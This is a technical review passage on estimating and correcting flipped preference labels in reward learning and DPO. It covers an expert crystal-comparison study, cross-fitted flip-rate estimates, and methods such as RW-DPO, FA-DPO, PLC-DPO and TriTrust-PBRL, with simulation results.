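Okabe and colleagues tried to separate flips from honest choices on close comparisons, which Hölder-DPO can't do. They had ten experts' votes on the same comparisons and a numerical score to check the votes against. They estimate that about 5% of the experts' labels are flipped, yet 21% of the votes contradict the score. They attribute most of that disagreement to an opinion that the experts share and the score leaves out.

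### Which band is flatter?

Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which depend on their momentum. A band structure plots those energies against momentum. Where a band is flat, the energy hardly changes with momentum and the electrons affect each other more strongly, which can lead to superconductivity or magnetism. Researchers look for flat bands near the Fermi level, roughly the energy up to which electrons fill the bands.

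The experts saw two crystals side by side, each with its composition, a picture of its structure and a plot of its bands within 0.4 electronvolts (eV) of the Fermi level. They picked the one with the flatter band or called a tie. The numerical score uses only bands that stay within 0.2 eV of the Fermi level over at least half of the plotted path. It is the smallest amount by which the energy of any such band varies there, so a lower score means a flatter band. Crystals with no qualifying band rank last.

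The researchers studied how experts differ using ten experts' judgments of the same 200 comparisons. A separate training set has 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons, not counting ties. Most of these comparisons have a single vote, as in most language data.

### Telling flips from weak preferences

A network gives each crystal a reward r. For a comparison with margin Δ in favour of crystal A, the model is

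p = σ(sΔ) and q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

where p and q are again the true and recorded chances of preferring A, and s is a scale that converts margins into log-odds. The estimator has to find both s and the flip rate ε. It allows only rates below one half, because of the sign ambiguity.

Comparisons with a clear winner are the most useful for estimating the flip rate ε. Raising ε by one point changes q by 1 − 2p points, which is almost a full point when p is 0.99 and nothing when p is one half. If the true preferences were known and the flip rate were 5%, one comparison with a 99% preference would provide as much information about the rate as about 100 comparisons with a 60% preference.

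A single comparison can't determine the flip rate, even when the preference is clear. If 82% of labels favour A, that could mean 90% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, or that 82% prefer A and nobody made a mistake. A low scale and a high flip rate both bring q closer to one half, and their effects differ only at large margins, as in this example.

| Margin | Share favouring A, with 10% flips and a scale of 1 | Share favouring A, with no flips and a scale of 0.75 |
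|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 99.8% |

Up to a margin of 2, the columns differ by little more than one percentage point, so it would take thousands of labels to tell them apart. At larger margins, flips limit how high the share can go, while a low scale only delays its rise towards 100%.

The network also chooses the margins, but it can't account for flips just by shrinking the large ones, because margins in the Bradley-Terry model have to add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 4. With 10% flips, the recorded log-odds for those three comparisons are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. Under a model without flips, the third would have to be 2.83, so no set of rewards fits all three. This additional assumption makes the flip rate identifiable. If real preferences level off below 100% for some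 other reason, the estimator will count the shortfall as flips.

Statisticians have met the same problem outside preference learning. In *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*, Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016) point out that the logistic curve is nearly straight between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Flips turn one straight line into another, so data from that range can't separate the error rate from the slope. In simulations with 300 observations, estimating both from the error-prone answers alone often gave error rates below zero or above one. When they also had the true answers for 60 of the 300, their preferred method estimated a true error rate of 10% with an average bias of about one percentage point. Checking a small set of labels can therefore help more than using a more sophisticated estimator.

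### Why the estimate needs held-out comparisons

On comparisons whose labels the network has memorised, the estimated flip rate falls towards zero. Okabe and colleagues therefore estimated the rate on comparisons that the reward network hadn't trained on:

1. They divided the comparisons into five groups, or folds, keeping all votes on the same comparison together.
2. They trained the reward and a flip rate jointly on four folds, then froze the reward and discarded that flip rate.
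3. They calculated the margins on the fifth fold and fitted the scale again, together with a provisional flip rate.
4. They calculated how plausible each flip rate from 0 to ½ was on the held-out labels, averaging over the plausible scales.

This is called cross-fitting, a name from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). Each fold is held out in turn, so every comparison contributes to the estimate without being scored by a reward trained on it. In a test on part of the expert labels, the estimate was 0.068 on the training comparisons and 0.304 on held-out ones. That test used a faulty margin that inflates the rate, so 0.304 isn't a good estimate either, but the gap shows how much memorisation can lower the estimate.

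Even with cross-fitting, the reward can confidently rank a new pair the wrong way round, and a correct label on that pair then looks like a flip. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which cross-fitting helped little unless the final estimate was also insensitive to small errors in the first model. Refitting the scale corrects rewards that are uniformly too large or too small, but not rewards in the wrong order.

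### The generalised Bayesian posterior

The fourth step uses a generalised Bayesian posterior:

plausibility of (ε, s) ∝ prior × exp(−η × total loss).

With η = 1 and the ordinary logarithmic loss, this is Bayes' rule. The crystal study instead uses a loss related to the Hölder-DPO loss. Doubling this loss would narrow the posterior without any new data, so η has to be set separately. The researchers chose η to make the posterior about as wide as the variation they would expect between samples. Their prior for ε has a mean of 0.10, and a prior on the scale keeps the scale from growing without limit when the reward predicts nearly every held-out label.

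The approach builds on Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, who put Kanamori and Fujisawa's way of estimating the share of outliers into this Bayesian form. With their default loss and the correct model, unlimited data would give an estimate of

ε(1 − ρ/C).

Here ε is the true share of outliers, ρ is the average over the outliers of the model's probability raised to a power γ, and C is the same average over clean data. When the model gives the outliers almost no probability, ρ is near zero and the estimate is right.

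When comparisons are close, flips bias this estimate towards zero, as they do Hölder-DPO's. With γ = 1 and a true flip rate of 20%, the formula gives 19.6% if every preference is 99% to 1%, 15.6% if it is 90% to 10%, and only 1.5% if it is 60% to 40%. The crystal study avoids this bias by modelling a flip as recording the opposite choice. If the preferences are known, q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p then gives the right ε for any p other than one half. Close comparisons make that estimate imprecise but don't bias it.

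There are also two theoretical reasons to be cautious about small estimates. First, the estimated rate can't be negative, so when there are no outliers it can only err upwards. It averaged 0.035 in one experiment on simulated data without outliers and 0.061 in another. Second, the estimate can include good data that the model fails to describe, so Fujisawa and colleagues call it a "model-relative" fraction. On California house prices, where the researchers had corrupted 20% of the values, the estimate was 24%.

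### Checks with known flip rates

Okabe and colleagues tested their estimator on 2,714 comparisons. They labelled each with the winner according to the numerical score, reversed a known share of the labels at random, and ran the estimator with two kinds of margin.

| Injected flip rate | Estimate from the reward margin | Estimate from the surrogate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
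| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

With the reward margin, the estimates increase with the true flip rate, and the 95% credible interval contains the true rate in all three conditions with flips. The estimate is close at 5% and 10% but almost eight percentage points too high at 20%. This may be because noisier labels produce a less accurate reward, whose errors then look like additional flips.

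The surrogate margin overstates the flip rate by 18 to 21 points every time. It comes from a version of DPO for diffusion models, which generate crystals by removing noise in many steps. DPO needs the probability of each crystal, which a diffusion model doesn't provide, so the surrogate compares how well the trained and reference models remove noise at one randomly chosen step. That adds random error to every margin, and a margin with the wrong sign makes a correct label look flipped. With no flips in the data, the surrogate gave 193 labels more than a 95% chance of being flipped, while the reward margin gave none more than 33%.

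Language models don't have this problem because they provide the probability of any text. But the comparison shows that an estimated flip rate can consist almost entirely of errors in the model's margins. The labels alone would not have revealed the 20-point error.

The estimator is better at measuring the flip rate than at finding the flipped labels. At injected rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the labels it ranked as most suspicious contained 6.6, 3.4 and 1.9 times as many flips as a random selection. Only 33% to 38% of those labels were flips, so reversing them all would have introduced more errors than it corrected.

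The score always picks the same winner, so every contrary label in the test was an injected flip. Real experts sometimes choose differently because two bands are about equally flat. Separating such choices from mistakes is the hardest part of the problem, and these checks don't show how well the estimator does it. A second test, on labels from a computed property of crystal vibrations, gave an estimate of 0.9% without injected flips and also followed the injected rate, but it has the same limitation.

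### Five per cent flips and 21% disagreement

The estimate for the experts' 3,504 training labels was 5.0%, or about 175 labels, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%, or 28 to 322 labels. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval was calculated as if the fitted reward were correct and no comparisons shared a crystal. The surrogate margin would have given an estimate of 20%.

The experts' agreement with each other gives a rough check. On the set that all ten judged, two experts agreed 86.5% of the time on average. If this excludes ties and their errors are independent, the rule for combining error rates gives an error rate of 7.3% per expert. It makes sense that this is slightly above 5%, since it also includes close calls.

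A developer who treated the score as the truth would have estimated a flip rate of 21%. Suppose the real rate is 5% and experts prefer A 90% of the time, so 86% of labels favour A. Correcting for 21% flips would give an estimated preference for A of 112%, and the margin in rDPO would grow without limit. Reversing every label that contradicts the score would be worse, because the model would learn only the score.

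The gap between 5% and 21% doesn't by itself prove that the experts share an opinion, because honest choices on close comparisons can also contradict the score, and the estimated flip rate excludes them. Experts did agree with the score more often when the two crystals' scores were further apart.

### Shared opinion or shared difficulty?

The set with ten votes per comparison allows a better test. If the score were right and the experts erred independently, the rule for combining error rates would predict how often any two of them disagree. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than predicted, so when experts departed from the score, they tended to do so together.

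That result is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose experts never err on half of the comparisons and err 40% of the time on the rest. Each expert's overall error rate is then 20%, which would predict 32% disagreement if errors were equally likely on every comparison. The experts would actually disagree 24% of the time, even without a shared opinion, because all their errors fall on the same hard comparisons.

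Okabe and colleagues tested this objection by grouping comparisons by the difference in score and predicting disagreement within each group. With ten groups, experts still disagreed 7.5 percentage points less than predicted. The researchers then simulated experts who find some comparisons hard but share no opinion. In these simulations, a hard comparison could make the experts guess, but could never make most of them choose against the score. The gap between predicted and simulated disagreement averaged 3.6 points and did not reach 7.5 in any of the 400 simulations. But 4% to 9% of the simulations reproduced the 44 out of 45, so the size of the gap is much better evidence of a shared opinion than the count.

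The clearest cases are six comparisons in which at least 80% of the votes went against the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such comparisons on average and never more than four. Guessing can't easily explain these six, but a misleading plot could. The test shows that the experts disagree with the score in the same direction, but it doesn't show that they are right.

The further argument is fairly good here because the score has known gaps. It leaves out bands that are very flat over less than half of the path, and anything more than 0.2 eV from the Fermi level, although the experts' plots extended to 0.4 eV. The researchers say the experts can apply their criterion but can't write it down. However, part of it was in the instructions. The training-set instructions specified a wide flat region, ideally isolated from other bands, and the score doesn't measure isolation.

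GPT-5.4 was also given the same images and question, but nothing about the score. It gave the same answer as the majority of experts on 25 of the 27 comparisons where the majority and the score differed. Habits peculiar to these ten people are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though the model was given the same guidance.

One result fits less well with a uniform flip rate of 5%. The researchers used the learned rewards to steer a crystal generator, and one of them compared its crystals with the unsteered generator's without knowing which was which. With a reward trained on all 3,504 votes, the steered crystals won 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With only the 1,172 votes that had gone through quality control, they won 65%. Uniform flips at 5% should make 3,504 labels worth about 2,800 clean ones, so the larger set should have done better. The difference is only about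 two standard errors and may be partly chance. But the uncontrolled votes may also contain errors that a single flip rate doesn't describe. (The quality control itself excluded an expert for agreeing with colleagues less than 75% of the time, so the study did treat some disagreement as a sign of poor work.)

### What carries over to language data

The crystal study is a good example of why labels that contradict a reference shouldn't all be counted as noise. It doesn't show that language datasets have a flip rate near 5%, or that most disagreement in them reflects a shared opinion.

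The experts had similar training and answered one narrow question, whereas the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose whichever answer they would rather receive, by any standard they liked. Their "slightly better" choices changed so often when repeated that the study tested its models only on pairs rated "much better". In the crystal study, the blinded rater repeated 47 comparisons and made the same choice as before in all of them, but this was only one person, who was also an author of the paper.

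Language annotators also hold opposing preferences on comparisons that aren't close. Zhang and colleagues found that people split over formatting, whether a model should refuse a request, and which of two refusals is better. If 15% of annotators firmly prefer the opposite of what the rest prefer, the recorded share levels off at 85% however large the margin. The crystal estimator would give a flip rate of 15%, even though nobody made a mistake.

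Other proposals for separating errors from opinions have the same difficulty. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards logically inconsistent labels as errors and keeps differences of degree, such as when one annotator calls the losing answer "normal" and another calls it "bad". This works when annotators agree on the winner, but not when they sincerely choose different ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Using a single reward with a single flip rate also reduces them to one target.

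Researchers can also make the opposite error and treat a shared mistake as a shared opinion. The crowd workers who built HH often preferred answers with invented web links. If most of them did, a reward model would learn this preference, the flip estimate would leave it out, and the test for shared opinion would count it as a common criterion. Finding the mistake would still require someone to check the links.

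## Flips concentrated on certain comparisons

An annotator who never clicks on links will misjudge most comparisons in which the worse answer contains an invented link, and may get everything else right. These errors add little to the overall flip rate, but the rate among such comparisons can exceed one half. A model that can distinguish these comparisons from others will then learn to score the worse answer higher in them.

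### A low average can hide a reversed preference

Suppose people truly prefer the better answer 90% of the time on every comparison. In one tenth of the comparisons, the worse answer contains an invented link, and 80% of the labels on those comparisons are flipped. None of the labels on the other comparisons are flipped.

| Comparisons | Share of data | Flip rate | Labels favouring the better answer | Learned margin |
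|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an invented link | 10% | 80% | 26% | −1.05 |
| All others | 90% | 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Both together | 100% | 8% | 83.6% | 1.63 |

A model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of comparisons would learn the margin in the bottom row for both, just as it would with uniform flips at 8%. A flexible model can distinguish them and learn a different margin for each. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* derives that DPO's best margin on a comparison is the log-odds of that comparison's own recorded label. With enough data, correct labels on other comparisons therefore don't improve the margin on the ones that are often flipped.

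Testing on held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem and would lead to choosing the wrong model. The model with the reversed preference agrees with 88.4% of those labels, while a model that has learned every true preference agrees with only 83.6%.

The share of comparisons with a flip rate of one half or more can be at most twice the overall flip rate. If the overall rate is 8%, that share is at most 16%. Even if the overall rate is only 1%, the share can be as high as 2%, and those comparisons could all concern one topic. Deliberate flips can do more harm than random ones at the same rate, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) treat them as a separate problem in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*.

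Errors also cluster on close comparisons, but Im and Li showed that errors caused only by difficulty can't reverse a preference. Even if another cause flipped 80% of the labels on a comparison where people prefer one answer 60 to 40, the margin would move only from 0.41 to −0.24, and the model would slightly favour an answer that is nearly as good.

Luo and colleagues add that a model learns which answers to rank higher from clear comparisons, but it can learn how strong the preferences are only from close calls. On clear comparisons, people almost always choose the same answer, whatever the exact strength of their preference. Flips on close calls therefore mostly distort the learned strength of the preferences rather than the ranking.

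### One weight for each comparison

A correction with a single flip rate can't repair a reversed region, because it treats every label alike. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues proposed in October 2026, gives each comparison its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If m is the margin in favour of the recorded winner, the model's probability for the recorded label becomes

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

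At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = ½ the label has no effect, and at w = 0 the method treats the label as reversed. Giving every comparison the same weight, 1 − ε, produces the mixture loss.

Slightly reducing a label's weight w greatly weakens its pull on the model when the model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one. For a label with a margin of −3, the pull is 0.95 at full weight, 0.26 at w = 0.9 and 0.08 at w = 0.75. The pull changes direction when w falls below 0.5.

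If every label has its own weight, the labels alone can't determine the reward, because any reward fits them if the weights reverse each label that contradicts it. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty on −log w, which is zero when w = 1. The penalty rises as soon as the weight drops below one, so lowering a weight improves the objective only if the model contradicts the label strongly enough. All other labels keep a weight of exactly one. At lower weights the penalty levels off, so completely reversing a label adds a fixed penalty that a strong enough contradiction can outweigh.

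Two settings control this. The first is how strongly the model's prediction must contradict a label before the label's weight falls, measured in units of the typical spread of the margins. The second is the weight below which further reductions carry no penalty. In the configuration meant for reversing flips, a label loses weight when the prediction contradicts it by more than 1 unit, and is reversed when the contradiction exceeds 1.87 units. In the configuration for language models, no weight can fall below 0.54, so the method weakens suspect labels but never reverses them.

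Training begins with ordinary DPO. The method calculates weights from the resulting margins, trains again with those weights, and repeats.

### Why a majority of correct labels isn't enough

RW-DPO relies on most comparisons being reliable. Because of the sign ambiguity, only the penalty distinguishes the correct reward from its opposite. It favours whichever reward requires reversing fewer labels. Training starts from ordinary DPO, so the method begins with a reward that fits the labels as given, not one that reverses them.

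But the method can fail even when a large majority of the labels are correct. Luo and colleagues analyse rewards that are weighted sums of features, so each reward corresponds to a direction in feature space. If two rewards differ in direction by 36° and the comparisons are spread evenly in all directions, the rewards rank 20% of them in opposite order. If the flips fall on exactly that 20%, every label matches the wrong reward wherever the preference is clear. Ordinary DPO then moves towards the wrong reward, where almost no clear label contradicts it, so RW-DPO has nothing to correct.

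Their consistency proof makes an assumption about the first model that excludes this case. The proof covers only a fixed number of passes and doesn't show that more passes improve the direction. It also doesn't cover the language-model configuration.

### How much the weights helped in simulation

Luo and colleagues simulated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with 10 or 50 features and repeated each setting 100 times. They measured the angle between the learned direction and the true one. If comparisons were spread evenly in all directions, a learned direction that was off by 18° would misrank one in ten.

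As expected under uniform flips, the weights barely changed the direction. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the directional error was 21.9° for ordinary DPO and 21.7° for RW-DPO, compared with 8.6° for a model trained on correct labels. RW-DPO did recover much of the lost strength, and the total error in the parameters, relative to their true size, fell from 0.63 to 0.38.

They then tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Each additional standard deviation of that feature made a flip about seven times as likely. The results resembled those for uniform flips when the features were symmetric, but the flips turned the learned direction when the features were skewed. A model trained on correct labels was off by 8.8° with the skewed features.

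| Flip rate | DPO | rDPO | Mixture loss | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 15.9° | 14.3° | 14.6° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 24.5° | 22.1° | 22.6° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 37.1° | 35.9° | 36.3° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.2° | 58.5° | 58.8° | 58.6° |

RW-DPO had the smallest error at flip rates up to 30%, but the improvement was modest. At 20%, flips added 15.5° to DPO's error, and RW-DPO removed less than a fifth of that. The mixture loss, which uses one flip rate for all comparisons, came within about half a degree of RW-DPO's error. At 40%, none of the methods worked. The researchers tuned all the methods on at least several hundred labels that they knew to be correct, and developers often lack such labels.

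The figures for finding individual flips come from a third simulation, in which only 5% or 10% of labels were flips and all of them were on clear comparisons. In the configuration meant for reversal, RW-DPO reversed 27% of the flips when they could fall on any comparison with at least 82% agreement, and 85% when they fell only on comparisons with at least 99% agreement. Of the labels it reversed, 98% to 99% were flips. PLC-DPO marked nearly every flip in the same data, but only 30% to 37% of the labels it marked were flips.

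These results don't apply to flips that form a consistent pattern. In the third simulation, the flips were scattered among clear comparisons that were otherwise mostly labelled correctly, so the model could learn the right preference from neighbouring comparisons.

### Learning which comparisons attract flips

FA-DPO, by Xu and colleagues, is designed to predict flips from visible properties of the comparison. Its loss is the mixture loss with a separate flip rate for each comparison. A logistic regression calculates that rate from three kinds of feature: the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are to the language model, and the rewards the model implicitly assigns to them. These features don't depend on which answer won. If the predicted rate exceeds one half, training favors the answer labeled as worse, so FA-DPO can in principle correct for a whole region of the feature space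 where labels are reversed.

Their experiments test exactly this situation. They set up a second logistic model with random starting values, used it to score each comparison, and reversed the labels of all those, and only those, that scored above 0.8. They adjusted the model until the desired share of the dataset was above that threshold. FA-DPO had to identify the reversed comparisons from the length features alone.

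The table shows how often Pythia-1B ranked unflipped test pairs from Golden HH correctly. The second column gives the accuracy predicted if DPO learns the affected region exactly backwards, is as accurate elsewhere as it would be without flips, and the region is as common in the test data as in the training data.

| Flip rate | Predicted for DPO | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
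| 10% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 59.8% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

DPO's results closely match the prediction, so it probably did learn reversed preferences in most of the region. rDPO did no better at high flip rates, while FA-DPO's performance barely dropped.

Golden HH makes the task easy, though. The preferred answer comes from GPT-4 whatever its length, so the comparisons outside the region can teach the model which answer is better inside it. The flips also came from the same type of model that FA-DPO uses to detect them. On UltraFeedback, where the two answers are harder to tell apart, FA-DPO reached 70.8% at a flip rate of 40%, compared with 51.9% for DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 78.9% and 65.0%. These are still large gains, but real annotators' mistakes may not depend so closely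 on length.

The theory behind FA-DPO doesn't cover learning the flip rates and the true preferences together. According to one theorem, the loss leads to the true preferences if the flip rate of each comparison is known. According to another, gradient descent quickly finds the right flip rates if the language model already predicts the true preferences. In practice, both are unknown at the start, and each has to be learned using the current estimate of the other.

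Xu and colleagues deal with this by training the flip model first, during a warm-up, when the language model has learned general patterns but hasn't yet memorised the flips. At a 20% flip rate on Golden HH, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with the warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it, about the same as ordinary DPO.

### Can a model check its own labels?

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, judges labels by the model's own margins, without extra features or a separate weight to estimate for each label. For each comparison, it takes the model's current margin, subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their spread. A high result counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low one that it is flipped, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. The method turns this evidence into three shares that add up to one and uses them to mix three losses,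 one that reinforces the label, one that reverses it, and one that pulls the margin towards zero.

PLC-DPO subtracts the average, so it can treat a label as suspect even when the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label, if the margin is smaller than usual. This may be one reason so many of its marks were wrong in the simulation.

With 20% injected flips, Cho and colleagues report a detection score of 0.731, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher flip share than a randomly chosen unaltered label. Guessing would score 0.5. The average flip share was 0.473 for injected flips and 0.197 for the other labels. Because the other labels are four times as numerous, they still receive over 60% of the total flip share. Some of these labels may already have been wrong in the original dataset.

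Like Hölder-DPO, PLC-DPO can entrench an early mistake, because it judges labels by the model's own predictions. It tries to prevent this by using ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training and phasing in corrections slowly. Cho and colleagues ran three checks for self-confirmation:

- Extending the ordinary DPO phase to 30% of training left the detection score almost unchanged, at 0.734.
- The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all the correction applied.
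- On 8,000 held-out pairs without injected flips, the flip share predicted where an independent reward model would dispute the label, with a score of 0.779.

The first two checks are reassuring about random flips, since ordinary DPO can still learn the correct preferences despite them. They are little help in a region where most labels are flipped, because a longer phase of ordinary DPO would only give the model more time to learn the wrong preferences there. The third check is more useful because it uses an outside judge. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

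Another of their tests suggests that detection depends heavily on which labels are flipped. They injected "hard-pair" flips, a term they don't define, and the detection score was 0.293 at a 5% flip rate, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. A score below 0.5 means that flipped labels looked more trustworthy than the others. This could happen if the model already disagreed with the original labels on the hard pairs, since flipping those labels would make them agree with the model.

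Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO and PLC-DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with uniform flips. About 26% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped labels when 10% of labels were flipped, and 51% when 30% were. PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped labels no more often than it would by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they took RW-DPO's weights from the second pass over the data but recalculated PLC-DPO's from the finished model, which may have memorised many flips.

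Finding flips probably isn't the main reason RW-DPO and PLC-DPO produce better text. Both had an average win rate of 54% against DPO trained without injected flips, even though their corrections were distributed differently, and both also beat it when no flips were injected. At a 30% flip rate, they ranked unflipped test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO (61.2% correct for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO, compared with 65.3%).

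### A flipped region or a real change of preference?

For the comparisons with invented links, 26% of the labels favoured answer A, which had no link. The formula in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* lets both the true preference and the flip rate vary between comparisons, so it allows several explanations for the 26%.

| People who truly prefer A | Flip rate | Labels favouring A |
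|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 26% |
| 26% | 0% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% |

A developer should reverse these labels if the first explanation is right, but not if either of the other two is. More labels from the same annotators would only give a more precise estimate of the 26%. This is the same sign ambiguity, confined to one region. Assuming an overall flip rate below one half doesn't resolve it, because the overall rate in the example is 8% under the first explanation, 0% under the second and 2% under the third, if the other labels have no flips.

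The methods in this section resolve the ambiguity by assuming that preferences carry over from other comparisons. RW-DPO uses a single reward that must fit all the data at a low penalty, while PLC-DPO uses the margins the model has learned so far. FA-DPO also assumes that its features can predict the flips. Assuming that preferences carry over is reasonable for invented links, because people who want accurate answers elsewhere presumably want them there too.

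FA-DPO fails when labels that seem flipped reflect what people actually want. For example, a model that has learned to favour informative answers can misclassify HH's harmlessness labels as flips. Refusals also tend to be short, so FA-DPO's length features could help it identify the labels that favour them. Reversing those labels would train the model to comply with harmful requests.

Settling the question requires information from outside the dataset, such as a rule about what the labels should reward or a few labels from people who don't share the suspected error. If 90% of careful annotators prefer A under one explanation and 26% do under another, the majority among ten independent labels points to the right explanation about 98% of the time or more. Finding which comparisons to check is harder. A developer sampling at random from the whole dataset would have to check about 100 comparisons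 to get ten from a region that makes up a tenth of it, and would still need to notice what those ten have in common.

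## Annotators who answer backwards

Crowd workers on HH's harmlessness task were told to pick the more harmful answer, so one who picked the safer answer instead would have reversed almost every label they gave. Answer length wouldn't help find these flips, because they come from one person rather than one kind of comparison. But if the dataset records who gave each label, training can estimate how reliable each annotator is and reverse the labels of someone who is consistently wrong.

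### A trust value that can fall below zero

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* does this for simulated robots, with a method called TriTrust-PBRL, or TTP. Annotators compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, and every annotator k has a trust value α. The chance that they prefer clip A to clip B is

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(α(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is a reward that all the annotators share. At α = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model. A larger α makes the annotator more consistent, α = 0 makes every choice a coin toss, and a negative α makes the annotator favour the clip with the lower reward. Training looks for the reward and the trust values that together minimise

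L = −Σ log σ(α(R(w) − R(l))),

where the sum runs over all the labels, w is the recorded winner and l the recorded loser.

Training adjusts α, the trust placed in an annotator, by moving it against the gradient of the loss. Let Δ be R(A) − R(B), and let y be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. Each label adds (σ(αΔ) − y)Δ to that gradient.

Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's and the annotator's trust α starts at zero, so the model predicts an even split. Each choice of A contributes (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1 to the gradient, which raises α, and each choice of B contributes +1, which lowers it. If the annotator picks A 90% of the time, the average gradient is −0.8, and α rises until σ(2α) = 0.9, at α = 1.10. If they pick A only 10% of the time, α falls to −1.10. If they pick at random, the contributions cancel on average at α = 0, and the average gradient moves α back toward zero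 if chance has shifted it.

This argument assumes the reward is fixed. In real training the reward changes at the same time, so TTP evaluates each annotator by comparing their labels with the reward model's current predictions.

### What a backwards annotator is worth

If the developer knows that an annotator is wrong 90% of the time, reversing every label makes that annotator as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, one label from either annotator is as informative as 16 labels from someone who is right 60% of the time.

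Suppose four annotators each label the same number of comparisons. Three are right 90% of the time, and the fourth is wrong 90% of the time.

| Treatment of the fourth annotator | Flip rate in the training data | Information, in units of one good annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels as given | 30% | 1 |
| Discard the labels | 10% | 3 |
| Reverse the labels | 10% | 4 |

Keeping the labels as given wastes the work of three people. Discarding them recovers most of the loss, and reversing them recovers the rest.

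### Two opposite rewards with the same likelihood

The difficulty is to know which annotators are backwards. Replace R with −R and every α with −α:

(−α)(−R(A) + R(B)) = α(R(A) − R(B)).

Every predicted probability depends only on this product, so the likelihood doesn't change. This is the same sign ambiguity, with several annotators. We can sort them into two camps by how they agree and disagree, but we can't tell from this which camp is right. If we choose the wrong one, a robot trained on the resulting reward, −R, will pursue the opposite of what people wanted.

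Doubling R and halving every α also leaves the likelihood unchanged. TTP removes this ambiguity by rescaling the trust values so that the largest absolute value is one. The paper proves that only the sign and an added constant then remain undetermined, provided that the comparisons link all the clips and annotators judge some of the same pairs.

The experiments don't meet the overlap condition, because each annotator judges separate pairs. If every clip had its own free score, one could reverse a single annotator's trust together with the scores of the clips that only they had judged, and the data would not rule it out. In practice, a single reward function links the annotators, because it scores everyone's clips from the same features.

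### Steering training to the right sign

TTP chooses the sign by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. Every clip starts with a reward of zero, and every annotator starts with the same small positive trust, 0.01. Rescaling raises all of these trust values to full trust, so the first updates treat every label as correct. Opposing labels partly cancel, and the reward moves in the direction most labels favour. Trust in annotators who oppose that direction then drops below zero, after which their labels support the same reward as everyone else's.

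By this argument, the condition applies to the pooled labels, not to the number of reliable annotators. Suppose three annotators are right 60% of the time and two are right 5% of the time. The reliable annotators are in the majority, but only 38% of the pooled labels are correct, so the first updates go in the wrong direction.

The researchers tested the choice of sign on artificial data with a known reward. Each annotator labelled 256 pairs. Reliable annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model, reversed ones followed it with the reward negated, and random ones chose either option with equal probability. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the correlation between the learned and true rewards was above 0.5.

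| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When most annotators answered backwards, training from zero learned the wrong sign every time. No problem was visible, because the wrong solution fits the labels just as well as the right one, with the trust values of the reversed annotators and the others swapped.

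When most annotators are reliable, large random starting rewards give the right sign in fewer than half of runs. The rescaling may be the reason. A large random reward contradicts about half of the labels, which pushes every trust value down from 0.01, and once a value falls below zero, the rescaling turns it into full distrust. This would also explain why large starting rewards often gave the right sign when most annotators were reversed. The problem is easy to avoid, because with the much smaller rewards that a typical network starts with, the three mixtures with more reliable than reversed annotators gave the right sign in at least 92% of runs.

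The researchers then tried all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, reversed and random annotators. Starting from zero, training found the right sign in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the two were tied. With more reversed annotators than reliable ones, it learned the reversed reward. Random annotators had little effect, though a large number of them made results near a tie less clear-cut.

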